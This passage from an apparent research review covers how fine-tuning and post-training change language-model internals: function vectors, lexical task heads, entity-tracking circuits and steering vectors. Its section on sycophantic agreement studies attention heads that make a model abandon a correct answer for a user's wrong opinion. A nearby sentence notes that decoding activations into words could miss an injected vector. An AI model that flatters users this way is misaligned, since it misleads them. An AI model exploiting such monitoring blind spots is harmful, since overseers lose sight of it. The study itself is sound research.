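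Suppose an old fact's right answer has a score of 5, other old answers have 2, and new answers have 0. Adding 8 to every new answer's score makes the model choose a new answer, but the right answer still ranks first among the old ones. The fact is hidden, and removing this shift recovers it. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

If the new answers come from all over the vocabulary, the pushes mostly cancel, leaving changes specific to each fact that build up slowly and don't reverse. Old facts whose answers lie in the same region as the new ones also erode this way, and removing the common shift barely helps them. So overshadowing is most likely when the new answers are concentrated and differ from the old ones, as when a model is trained on a few sentiment labels or option letters. This may be why tuned models so often give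 old questions answers in the new format, but that is a guess, since the experiments tested facts rather than instruction following.

Damage to the output embeddings depends on which tokens are missing from the new data. *A Deafening Silence* measures the share of tokens in the old text that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For the Pythia models, this share was 33.9% with math, 55.9% with code and 63.2% with Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order. However, the Korean runs used a higher learning rate, which accounts for some of the difference. Freezing the lowest layers helped with the biographies, but it slightly increased forgetting when Qwen was trained on Korean, and Qwen also learned less.

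The length of training also matters. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, almost all of the visible forgetting happened in the first 150 steps, when nearly every fact was still recoverable. The recoverable share then fell by about 4 points over the remaining 62,350 steps. A sudden drop early in fine-tuning is therefore more likely to be overshadowing than actual damage, which tends to build up gradually. Old skills are most likely to survive short LoRA runs in a language the model already knows, like most of the runs in the function-vector studies.

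## Which stages of post-training make instructions work as function vectors

Most of the forgetting experiments take a post-trained model and train it further. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) study the earlier step, from base model to chat model, in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They extracted function vectors from written instructions and found that these vectors work better when they come from a post-trained model. In three of five cases, a vector from the post-trained model worked almost as well in the base model. The base model could evidently do the tasks already, so post-training may mainly have improved how well the model identifies the task an instruction describes.

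### Extracting a function vector from an instruction

An instruction such as "Map country names to their capitals" has no answers to shuffle, so the usual way of spoiling a prompt doesn't work. Davidson and colleagues therefore replaced the whole instruction with uninformative text of about the same length. They used three kinds:

- strings of tokens that make no sense together, but that the model finds about as probable as the tokens of the instruction
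- opening words of Wikipedia passages, such as "A major German defensive position"
- instructions for other tasks, such as "Create a plural from this"

The search for heads then works as it does with examples, except that the average output patched into each head comes from prompts with a real instruction.

The choice of text affects what a head must do to score well. If the prompt contains an instruction for another task, the head has to change which task the model does. Nonsense and Wikipedia passages don't call for any task, so a head can also score well by signaling that there is a task at all. Still, the top heads differed little between the three kinds of text, and Davidson and colleagues averaged the effects over all of them.

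Davidson and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 405B examples of each task and asked it to infer the task and write ten prompts that might help a smaller model do it. They repeated this 20 times for short instructions and 20 times for longer ones. The instructions varied in quality (one for antonyms was "Create a counter-term"), so they kept the five that gave each model the highest accuracy on each task. They then averaged each attention head's output over 100 prompts, measured its causal effect on 25 prompts, and summed the average outputs of the 20 heads with the largest effects.

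They used 50 simple tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection and twelve models. Eight are the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.2 3B. The other four are successive versions of OLMo 2 7B, from an earlier generation of the Olmo family.

### How well the vectors work

Davidson and colleagues tested an instruction vector by injecting it about a third of the way through the model's layers while the prompt contained only a question, such as "Q: Egypt A:". In the best models, accuracy rose from below 20% to above 50%. A written instruction raises accuracy considerably more, from 7.7% to 85.1% in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

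The instruction vectors were more effective in post-trained models than in base models, and less effective in the 1-billion-parameter models than in larger ones. They also did poorly on prompts with ten shuffled examples, where demonstration vectors do well. This may be partly because the procedure picks instruction heads for their effect on prompts without examples, and the signal from these heads may be too weak to outweigh the misleading examples.

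Adding both the instruction vector and the demonstration vector usually worked better than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues took this as evidence that the two contain different information. But when they added the same vector twice as a control, some models did about as well as with both vectors. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the stronger intervention rather than from different information.

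### Separate heads for instructions and examples

The two kinds of vector come mostly from different heads. The top 20 heads for instructions and the top 20 for examples share 7 heads in both versions of Llama 3.2 3B, and 4 in both versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Two random sets of 20 would share less than one head on average, so the overlap is larger than chance would produce.

Post-training changed where the instruction heads are. In the base models, the heads that matter only for instructions are several layers deeper on average than the demonstration heads, but in the post-trained models the two groups are at almost the same depth. The demonstration heads changed little. The number of heads that matter for both instructions and demonstrations stayed the same, and their outputs on instructions and on examples were no more alike than before.

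The heads' average causal effects changed as well. The table gives them in percentage points, before and after post-training:

| Heads | Prompts | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction heads | Instructions | 0.36 → 0.72 | 0.28 → 0.67 |
| Demonstration heads | Examples | 1.39 → 2.56 | 1.36 → 1.47 |
| Instruction heads | Examples | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
| Demonstration heads | Instructions | 0.18 → 0.27 | 0.10 → 0.19 |

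In the larger model, the effect of the instruction heads more than doubled, while the effect of the demonstration heads rose by less than a tenth. This fits the idea that post-training mainly changes how models handle instructions. In the smaller model, both effects roughly doubled, which fits this idea less well.

All the effects on instruction prompts are small. A typical top head raises the probability of the right answer by well under one percentage point, so the model seems to spread the task over many heads. If so, a vector built from 20 heads will capture less of the signal from instructions than from examples.

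Davidson and colleagues also mixed the two procedures, taking the heads from one kind of prompt and their outputs from the other. Instruction heads with outputs from example prompts mostly made better vectors than demonstration heads with outputs from instruction prompts. They conclude that learning from examples is more basic to these models, and that following instructions uses heads that play a minor role in learning from examples. The causal effects support this only in absolute terms. In the base 8B model, instruction heads have a larger effect on example prompts (0.31) than demonstration heads have on instruction prompts (0.10). But relative to the best heads for each kind of prompt, instruction heads have less than a quarter of the effect and demonstration heads about a third. So it isn't clear which group is more useful outside its own kind of prompt.

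### Giving a base model the post-trained model's vector

The first test of what post-training adds is to extract an instruction vector from a post-trained model and inject it into its base model. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, this raised the base model's accuracy almost to the level the vector reaches in the post-trained model. It worked much better than the base model's own instruction vector.

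Only the vector changes in this comparison, while the base model and the questions stay the same. A vector averaged over many countries can't contain the capital of Egypt, so the base model must supply both the fact and the computation that retrieves it. Its poor results with its own vector therefore don't come from an inability to do the tasks.

Some of the imported vector's advantage might still come from its length. If it pointed in the same direction as the base model's own vector but were twice as long, injecting it would equal adding the base model's vector twice, which the control shows can help. Davidson and colleagues don't report the lengths. Scaling both vectors to the same length would settle this, and injecting the base model's vector into the post-trained model would show whether it is weak there too.

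Earlier work found similar transfer with a different kind of vector. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) used the difference between a model's activity with and without a formatting instruction, such as writing only in lowercase, as a vector. Vectors from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 made the base versions follow such instructions more often. In the 2-billion-parameter model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors, even when the prompt also contained the written instruction. These instructions concern the form of a whole response, so the transfer isn't limited to one-word answers.

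The two Llama 3.2 models are an exception, because the post-trained vector had little effect in their base versions or made them slightly worse. One possible reason is that the base 3B model already produced an effective instruction vector, which left less room for improvement.

How Meta made these models may also matter. According to *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta cut both models down from Llama 3.1 8B and then trained them to match the outputs of the 8B and 70B models. If those larger models had already had post-training, the small base models could have picked up some of its effects, but Meta doesn't specify which versions it used. The accuracy scores give this explanation little support, because post-training still made a considerable difference: with written instructions, the base 3B model scored 71.1% and the post-trained one 83.3%.

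Vectors from a tuned model don't always work in its base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested vectors for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Vectors from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as its own vectors did, but neither kind made the base model backtrack. Fine-tuning seems to have changed how the model uses the signal. Since transfer can fail in this way, the successful transfer of instruction vectors is evidence about the simple tasks they were tested on.

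### Four versions of OLMo 2

The second test compared the stages of post-training. The developers of OLMo 2 released the 7B model after each stage, so Davidson and colleagues could extract instruction vectors from the base model and from the versions that followed supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and, finally, reinforcement learning. Demonstration vectors worked in all four versions. Instruction vectors were least effective in the base model, improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference tuning, but changed very little after reinforcement learning.

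The table's data amounts and IFEval scores come from the developers' report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. The next-to-last column gives the average accuracy that Davidson and colleagues measured with the instruction written in the prompt.

| Version | Training added | Effect of the instruction vector | Accuracy with a written instruction | IFEval |
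|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | | Lowest | 82.4% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 939,104 prompts | Higher | 83.9% | 66.9 |
| Preference tuning | 366,700 prompts | Higher again | 83.2% | 73.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | Up to 100,000 attempts | Little change | 83.6% | 72.3 |

The effect of preference tuning makes sense because this stage partly rewarded following instructions. GPT-4o rated the candidate responses on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and how well they followed the instruction, and the developers used the ratings to choose the better response in each pair. The IFEval score also rose by 6.1 points in this stage and hardly changed in the next, much like the effect of the vectors.

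The last result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The final stage used only mathematics problems and prompts with checkable constraints, and its learning rate was a fiftieth of the one used for supervised fine-tuning. It raised accuracy on grade-school math, its main target, from 82.6% to 85.1%. In the 1B, 13B and 32B versions of OLMo 2, the same stage raised IFEval scores by 1.8 to 3.0 points. Instruction vectors from those models might therefore show a gain that those from the 7B model don't.

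The stages also build on each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes by itself. Preference tuning might have had more effect if it had come first, and reinforcement learning might have had more effect on a model with more left to learn.

Stronger heads don't fully explain why OLMo 2's instruction vectors improved. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top demonstration heads had 4.8 times the average effect of the top instruction heads before post-training and 2.2 times afterwards. In OLMo 2, the ratio rose from 2.1 in the base model to 2.7 in the final one, so the instruction heads became weaker relative to the demonstration heads even as their combined vector became more useful.

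### The step from instruction to task

In the formula that separates task inference from task execution, the transfer results suggest that the base models already had most of $P(y \mid \theta, x)$, the ability to do the task once $\theta$ is given. Post-training would then mainly raise $P(\theta \mid x)$, the probability that the model infers the right task from the prompt, when the prompt contains an instruction.

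Ordinary test scores provide a check that doesn't depend on function vectors. An instruction and a set of examples call for the same task, so better execution should help with both kinds of prompt. If post-training mainly improves how a model gets from an instruction to the task, accuracy should rise more with instructions. These are the average scores of Davidson and colleagues before and after post-training:

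| Model | With an instruction | With ten examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.2% → 77.2% | 74.0% → 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.7% → 85.1% | 82.1% → 84.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 71.1% → 83.3% | 75.3% → 79.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.8% → 66.0% | 65.6% → 69.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.4% → 83.6% | 72.9% → 77.4% |

In all four Llama models, post-training raised accuracy with instructions about three times as much as accuracy with examples. This is good evidence that it improved the models' ability to work out the task from an instruction. Accuracy with examples also rose a little, so post-training may have improved execution or answer format as well. In the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, further training on a few narrow tasks always lowered few-shot accuracy on general tests. Broad post-training evidently doesn't have to damage a model's ability to learn from examples.

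OLMo 2 is an exception to the pattern. Its base model was already 82.4% accurate when given a written instruction, and the final model was only 1.2 points better, which is less than the standard error of either score. Yet the instruction vectors clearly improved over the same stages. The base model must therefore have been able to work out the task from the instruction, but in a way that the extraction procedure captured poorly.

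The base model was so good at this because it had already trained on instructions. Near the end of pretraining, the developers trained it on a mix of 50 billion tokens, 16.6% of which came from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. It had seen more than 8 billion tokens of instruction data before post-training began, so it isn't a base model in the strict sense of having trained only on ordinary text. The comparison of stages may therefore understate the effect of instruction data on a model that has never seen any.

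The accuracy scores may also understate the benefit of post-training, because they use the five best instructions for each model. A base model might do well with carefully chosen wording and much worse with an ordinary request. Testing all four versions of OLMo 2 on the same randomly chosen instructions would show whether post-training makes the model less sensitive to wording.

The procedure sums the outputs of 20 attention heads at the last token and injects the result at one layer, so it can miss an instruction's effect if a base model represents the task at earlier tokens, across several layers or in its multilayer perceptrons. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) found that base versions of OLMo 2 already distinguish between instructions for different tasks, and they argue that post-training enables these representations to select the right circuits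 in later layers. *Weight Patching* (2026), which compares the weights of base and instruction-tuned models, suggests that neurons in early layers carry the instruction and that attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it. If so, attention heads are only part of what post-training changes.

Base models can often do the task that an instruction describes, and OLMo 2 does so about as well before post-training as after it. The evidence suggests that post-training makes the instruction produce a more compact signal, which can trigger the task even when the instruction is absent. In the Llama models, post-training also makes the model do the right task more often.

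Researchers have made similar arguments about other abilities. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that training for reasoning mostly teaches a model when to use methods it already has. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites research in which supervised and preference tuning made models better at using information in the prompt, largely by reusing mechanisms from the starting model.

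### Injection layers, simple tasks and small models

Injecting at a fixed depth makes some base models look worse than they are. The main results for Llama 3.1 8B use layer 11 of 32, but the base model's instruction vector worked best at layer 15. Its instruction heads sit deeper than those of the post-trained model, so layer 11 may be too early for their signal. This explanation doesn't fit the base Llama 3.2 3B, which also has deeper instruction heads but whose vector worked best at layer 9 of 28, the layer used in the main results. When Davidson and colleagues chose the best layer for each model, accuracy rose but the overall pattern remained. Post-trained vectors still helped base models, and OLMo 2 still improved after the same two stages.

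The tasks are a more serious limitation. They include translating a word, naming a capital and picking the fruit from a list of animals, and most have one-word answers. The results for each task leave out models that couldn't do it often enough with the chosen instructions, so the experiments focus on abilities the base models already had. They can't show whether post-training teaches new skills, or how a model handles a request with several parts.

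The selection of datasets also makes it harder to compare these results with the research on forgetting. Davidson and colleagues left out six classification datasets because the generated instructions often didn't specify the form of the answer. One of them was CommonsenseQA. Jiang and colleagues found that injection restored much of the accuracy lost on that test, and the form of the answer was probably a large part of the problem there. With instructions that specify the form, researchers could run the test and follow an instruction vector from the base model through post-training and then further fine-tuning.

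None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters, and Davidson and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and setting only once. Todd and colleagues extracted demonstration vectors from models with up to 70 billion parameters, which makes it plausible that instruction vectors also work at that size. But larger base models may follow instructions better, so post-training might change their accuracy as little as it did in OLMo 2.

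## The same attention heads before and after instruction tuning

Instruction function vectors work better after post-training. Training doesn't add attention heads, but it could give existing heads new roles or strengthen the roles they already have, and comparing vectors doesn't show which happened. To find out, researchers identify the heads behind one behavior in a base model and compare them with those in a tuned version. They have mostly found the same heads in the same roles, often with a stronger effect after tuning. Training for long reasoning may be an exception.

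### The entity-tracking circuit

Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, which means keeping track of which object is where. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". The right continuation is "apple", and a random pick among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

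In the first Llama 7B, from 2023, they identified a circuit (a set of parts that carry out a task together) made up of 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group collects information where the prompt first mentions the box. The second works out the object's position in the text, and the third passes this position to the last token. The fourth uses the position to find the object and copy it.

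To test whether these heads are enough, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average. They did this in Llama and in three fine-tuned versions of it:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat 7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
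| FLoat 7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored at most 1%. The circuit found in Llama therefore exists in all four models, and it works better in the two trained on arithmetic. But the improvement in these 72 heads accounts for less than half of the 16 points that Goat and FLoat gained. When Prakash and colleagues searched those two models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads had the same functions as the originals, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the circuit and added more heads to it.

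They then ran the same prompt through a tuned model and the base model, Llama, and copied the outputs of some heads from the tuned model into Llama. Copying only the fourth group raised Llama to the accuracy of the arithmetic models. The output of those heads already contains the object, however, so the patch partly just transfers the tuned model's answer. Copying heads that carry only the position also helped substantially, and this result is more informative. Llama could evidently use a better position signal from a tuned model, much as base models could use instruction vectors from post-trained ones.

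This evidence comes from one task, and Prakash and colleagues caution that more tasks and models are needed to establish whether the pattern is typical. It is also mainly evidence about arithmetic training, because Vicuna, the only one of the three that resembles an instruction-tuned model, hardly improved at entity tracking.

### The logit lens

The heads in the next comparison are ones whose output researchers can read as words, using a technique called the logit lens. The lens takes the model's last step, which scores every token with the output embeddings, and applies it early, to the residual stream after a middle layer. The score of token $t$ after layer $\ell$ is

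$$s_t = w_t \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

where $w_t$ is the token's output embedding and LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model normally applies just before this step. The tokens with the highest scores are roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Researchers can interpret the output of a single head in much the same way. If the output points mostly in the direction of the embedding of "opposite", they interpret it as "opposite".

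The lens needs no training, so it can't learn an answer that the model doesn't represent. But it detects only information that already points in the direction of the right output embedding. Early layers often hold information in other forms, so a vector that the lens can't decode may still contain information.

### Heads whose output names the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, used the lens to find what they call lexical task heads. (This is a different Yang from the one whose team trained task vectors by gradient descent.) For each of 17 simple tasks, they listed words that describe the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. A head counts as a lexical task head on a prompt if any of the ten words it promotes most strongly is on the task's list. It counts for a style of prompt if it meets this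 test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, for example, head 25 of layer 16 reads as "cities" on the prompt "The capital city of Japan is". It also reads as "cities" on "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", where copying can't explain the result because the word "city" doesn't appear. When the task is to name the maker of a product, the same head reads as "companies".

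Yang and colleagues identified each task's lexical task heads separately for prompts with written instructions and prompts with examples, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On average, 73% of a task's heads were the same for both kinds of prompt. Similar tasks also shared many of these heads, while unrelated tasks often had different ones.

Researchers tested what the heads do by averaging their outputs over many prompts for a task, multiplying the averages by a constant, and patching them into bare prompts such as "Japan:". The model then gave the capital more often, and the effect was similar whether the outputs came from instructions or from examples. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have this effect. Across the 17 tasks, patching recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, so these heads carry most of the task signal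 for some tasks and little of it for others.

The method also works beyond one-word answers. When Yang and colleagues moderately strengthened the heads that read as "Python", the model finished JavaScript programs in Python 90% of the time. Strengthening those heads too much made the model just repeat the word "Python".

### Why some prompts fail

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect a model's accuracy on the same task. On antonyms, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy varied by a factor of four between different instructions and sets of examples. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads than prompts that failed, and activated them more strongly. Adding examples to a prompt also increased these heads' activation, and in 14 of the 17 tasks accuracy rose with the strength or number of active heads.

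Yang and colleagues then patched the average outputs from successful prompts into failed ones. Scaling up these outputs fixed some of the failures. It also made a second group of heads, whose output reads as the answer itself, more likely to promote the right answer. The lexical task heads therefore seem to help specify the task for later heads that retrieve the answer. Accuracy on these prompts started at zero by design and could only go up, so the gain is easy to overestimate. But an arbitrary strong disturbance probably would not have had the same effect, since patches from a related task failed in the earlier test.

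In some failures, an example in the prompt fits more than one task. Given the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model should name the maker, Dodge, but answers "America". The Hwasong-6 example fits both "name the maker" and "name the country", and including it weakened the heads for companies and strengthened those for countries.

In another test, the model had to pick the even number from a pair. It was right 94% of the time when the examples were unambiguous, and 0% of the time when the even number always came first in the examples. Yang and colleagues count the second result as a failure, but picking the first number fits those examples as well as picking the even one.

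Both kinds of failure closely resemble overshadowing, although they occurred without fine-tuning on a narrow task. The model has the skill, but the prompt signals the task too weakly or activates a competing one. Measuring lexical task heads before and after such fine-tuning would show whether forgetting works the same way.

### The same heads in base models

Yang and colleagues repeated the search in the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The base models also had lexical task heads, though fewer for most tasks. These were mostly the same heads as in the tuned models, and patching them had a similar effect.

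Tuning may not have given the additional heads a new function. A head counts only if it names the task on at least 10% of prompts, so one that did so on 9% before tuning and 11% afterwards would look new even though it had hardly changed.

Patching has a similar effect in both models, but the strength of the signal may still differ. The researchers multiply the outputs before patching them, which can make up for a weak signal in the base model. The result shows that the heads in the base model carry a usable task signal, but not that ordinary prompts activate them as strongly as in the tuned model.

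### How shared and separate heads fit together

Yang and colleagues selected heads by different criteria from Davidson and colleagues, and the two studies mostly found different heads. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 function-vector heads that Yang and colleagues extracted were largely separate from the model's lexical task heads. This may explain why the 73% overlap seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' finding that instructions and examples rely on mostly different function-vector heads.

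Function-vector heads are attention heads that raise the probability of the right answer when researchers patch them individually, even if their output has no readable meaning. A lexical task head promotes a word that describes the task, regardless of how much the head affects the answer by itself. A head can easily meet one criterion and fail the other.

Function-vector rankings also average over many tasks, which lowers the rank of specialized heads. A hypothetical head that raises the probability of the right answer by 3 percentage points on capitals and does nothing on 49 other tasks would have an average effect of 0.06 points, far below the 0.67 points of the top instruction heads in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Yang and colleagues select heads for each task separately, so such a head could still be a lexical task head for capitals.

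A model can therefore represent a task in at least two ways at once. Lexical heads promote words for the task whatever the prompt's style, while function-vector heads depend more on the style and push the model towards carrying out the task. The evidence doesn't show how much each set contributes. Switching off the function-vector heads while patching the lexical heads, and then doing the reverse, would show whether either set can work without the other.

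### Injection works better after tuning

If tuning strengthens existing parts, a tuned model might also respond better to a task vector taken from its own activity. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this on 12 tasks with the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The vectors differ from the function vectors discussed so far because Nadaf didn't select any heads. Each vector is the average residual stream on prompts with five examples minus the average on the same prompts without them:

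$$v = \operatorname{mean} h_\ell(\text{with examples}) - \operatorname{mean} h_\ell(\text{without examples})$$

Nadaf extracted a vector for each of eight wordings of every task, injected it into prompts without examples, and kept the layer and strength that gave the highest accuracy. Instruction tuning raised this accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points in Llama, 9 in Gemma and 7 in Mistral. On the capitals task, Llama's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 92.0%.

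A tuned model might simply be better at the tasks, but Nadaf's other scores suggest that there is more to it. This table gives the averages over the 12 tasks, before and after tuning:

| Model | No examples | Five examples | No examples, vector injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% → 27.3% | 55.8% → 63.5% | 47.0% → 68.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.3% → 39.4% | 65.8% → 64.4% | 67.0% → 75.8% |
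| Mistral 7B | 19.4% → 20.6% | 38.8% → 36.2% | 43.9% → 51.3% |

Accuracy with a vector rose in all three models, while accuracy with examples rose only in Llama. Longer vectors can't explain the gain either, because Nadaf chose the best strength for each model separately, and Llama's vectors were on average a fifth shorter after tuning.

Choosing the best layer and strength inflates all the scores in the last column, for base and tuned models alike. The scoring also inflates results on the task of giving a word's first letter. An answer counts as correct if it contains the expected text, so repeating the word is enough. Llama's largest gain, 42 points, was on this task. Without it, the average gain would still be 19 points.

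Nadaf's experiment put each vector back into the model it came from, so it can't distinguish better vectors from a better response to them. Injecting the tuned models' vectors into the base models, as Davidson and colleagues did with instruction vectors, would show whether tuning also improves the signal models get from examples.

### Vectors that don't read as words

The logit lens rarely converts Nadaf's vectors into meaningful words, unlike the output of lexical task heads. Even some vectors that gave over 90% accuracy decoded to fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". Only 0.3 to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to any question in the task. This fits the finding that function-vector heads and lexical task heads are mostly separate. But the limits of the lens could also explain the result, because many of the vectors worked best in early layers, where the lens is least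 reliable.

Nadaf also used the lens to look for the right answer in the residual stream. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, injecting the vector worked even though the lens almost never showed the answer among the top ten tokens at any layer. On the capitals task with the base Llama, injection reached 88.0% accuracy with the best wording, while the lens showed the answer for at most 5.6% of the questions.

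This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the main comparison applied the lens to prompts without the vector. The base Llama answered only 8% of those prompts correctly, so there was little reason to expect the capital to be readable. Nadaf checked again after injecting the vector and could still read the capital in at most 7.8% of cases. But the lens shows only predictions for the next token, while an answer counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the next five. If the model first writes a line break or "the city of", it can be right even though the capital doesn't show up in the lens.

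Nadaf concludes that the vectors encode an instruction for what to compute, not the answer, as the experiments of Todd and colleagues had suggested. The logit lens results also suggest that someone who monitors a model by decoding its activations into words could miss an injected vector.

### Heads that carry the user's opinion

Doing what a prompt asks can conflict with giving the right answer. In sycophantic agreement, for example, a model that knows the answer changes it to match the user's mistaken opinion. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) investigated which attention heads cause this, mainly in the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B.

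Chen and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from the science subjects of MMLU. A plain prompt contains only the question and its four options, while an opinion prompt adds a sentence such as "I believe the answer is (B)", where B is wrong. At least one wrong opinion changed the model's answer on 32.8% of the questions that it reliably answered correctly with the plain prompt, and they studied these questions.

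Let $\Delta$ be the score of the right answer minus the score of the user's answer. Chen and colleagues replace a head's output on the opinion prompt with its output on the plain prompt and measure how much of the shift this undoes:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

In an invented example, the right answer leads by 4 on the plain prompt and trails by 2 on the opinion prompt. Patching one head reduces the deficit to 1.4. The effect is (−1.4 + 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.1, so this head accounts for a tenth of the shift.

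A head with a large effect could carry the opinion or just help produce whatever answer the model has selected. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues used a third prompt with no opinion, in which the right answer and a wrong one swap letters. The model's answer changes here too, but because the correct letter has changed. Heads in layers 17 to 31 had similar effects in both comparisons, so they probably retrieve the answer. Some heads in earlier layers mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion.

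Patching the four strongest of these opinion heads reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5% on the selected questions. Switching off a single opinion head raised accuracy on the opinion prompts by up to 44 points and lowered it on plain prompts by at most 6. The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's preferred answer more than the answer itself. When the researchers moved the opinion heads' output to an unrelated question, it promoted the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as the retrieval heads' output did.

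Eight of the top ten opinion heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Some of the other heads involved in that case seem to suppress the model's first answer, so a model can yield to a user in more than one way.

### What tuning does to the opinion heads

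Chen and colleagues then compared the tuned Llama with its base model. For both models, they reworded the opinion as a flat statement ("The answer is (B).") because a base model has no clear convention for who "I" refers to.

The base and instruction-tuned models shared nine of their top ten retrieval heads and seven of their top ten opinion heads. The ten strongest retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in both models (0.118 and 0.117). The ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

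Choosing the heads that are strongest in the tuned model exaggerates this difference somewhat, since heads that score high there by luck are more likely to be chosen. Using all the early heads avoids this problem. Their effects in the two models have a correlation of 0.68, and regressing the tuned model's effects on the base model's gives a slope of 1.33. The slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 1.33/0.68, or almost twice, as large in the tuned model. For the retrieval heads, the ratio is only 1.05. The doubling is therefore unlikely to come only from the choice of heads.

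Part of the difference could come from the prompts. The tuned model was given the statement in its usual chat format, which marks it as coming from a user, while the base model was given plain text in which "The answer is (B)." came before another "The answer is (". Induction heads can continue such a repetition by copying, so the opinion heads might contribute less to the base model's answer.

The measure gives each head's share of the shift only on questions where both models gave in, so the result also doesn't show that tuning makes a model agree with users more often. If a base model gave in on 60 questions out of 100 and the tuned one on 20, the opinion heads could still account for a larger share of the tuned model's shift on those 20.

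### Tuned models resist a short false claim

In a related experiment, tuned models followed false statements less often. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, put a false fact in the prompt, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", and measured how often the model followed it instead of its own knowledge. The claim appeared either as a single sentence or within a short, coherent passage with supporting details.

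| Model | One sentence, base → tuned | Passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models much more resistant to a bare claim but barely more resistant to a passage. The models are smaller than the one Chen and colleagues studied, and the claims aren't opinions that a user expresses in conversation, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that tuning can strengthen the heads that carry a user's claim while the model as a whole becomes more likely to reject one, so tuning doesn't simply make models follow the prompt more or less.

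Pandere and colleagues also found that mostly the same heads determine, before and after tuning, whether a model answers from the prompt or from its own knowledge. Eight or nine of the top ten heads were the same in both versions (the number of shared heads divided by the number in either list was 0.67 to 0.82). Switching off the five heads that most favored the prompt reduced how often the base models followed false claims in the prompt by 31 to 83 percentage points, while switching off random heads in late layers had little effect.

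The connections between parts of the model changed more than the heads did. By the same measure, the overlap between the 50 most important connections before and after tuning was 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen. Tuning may therefore leave the parts in place but change how information flows between them, which a list of heads can't show.

### Heads that become active in reasoning models

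The strongest evidence that training brings new heads into a circuit comes from models trained to reason at length before answering. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, traced circuits for competition mathematics in small Qwen models before and after such training. When a model was trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, about two-thirds of the original heads stayed in the circuit, but many new ones joined. In supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, about half of the additional heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training.

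The circuits aren't directly comparable, however. Park and colleagues traced the reasoning model's circuit on text such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and the original model's circuit on that model's more direct answers. Some heads may look new only because the text is different.

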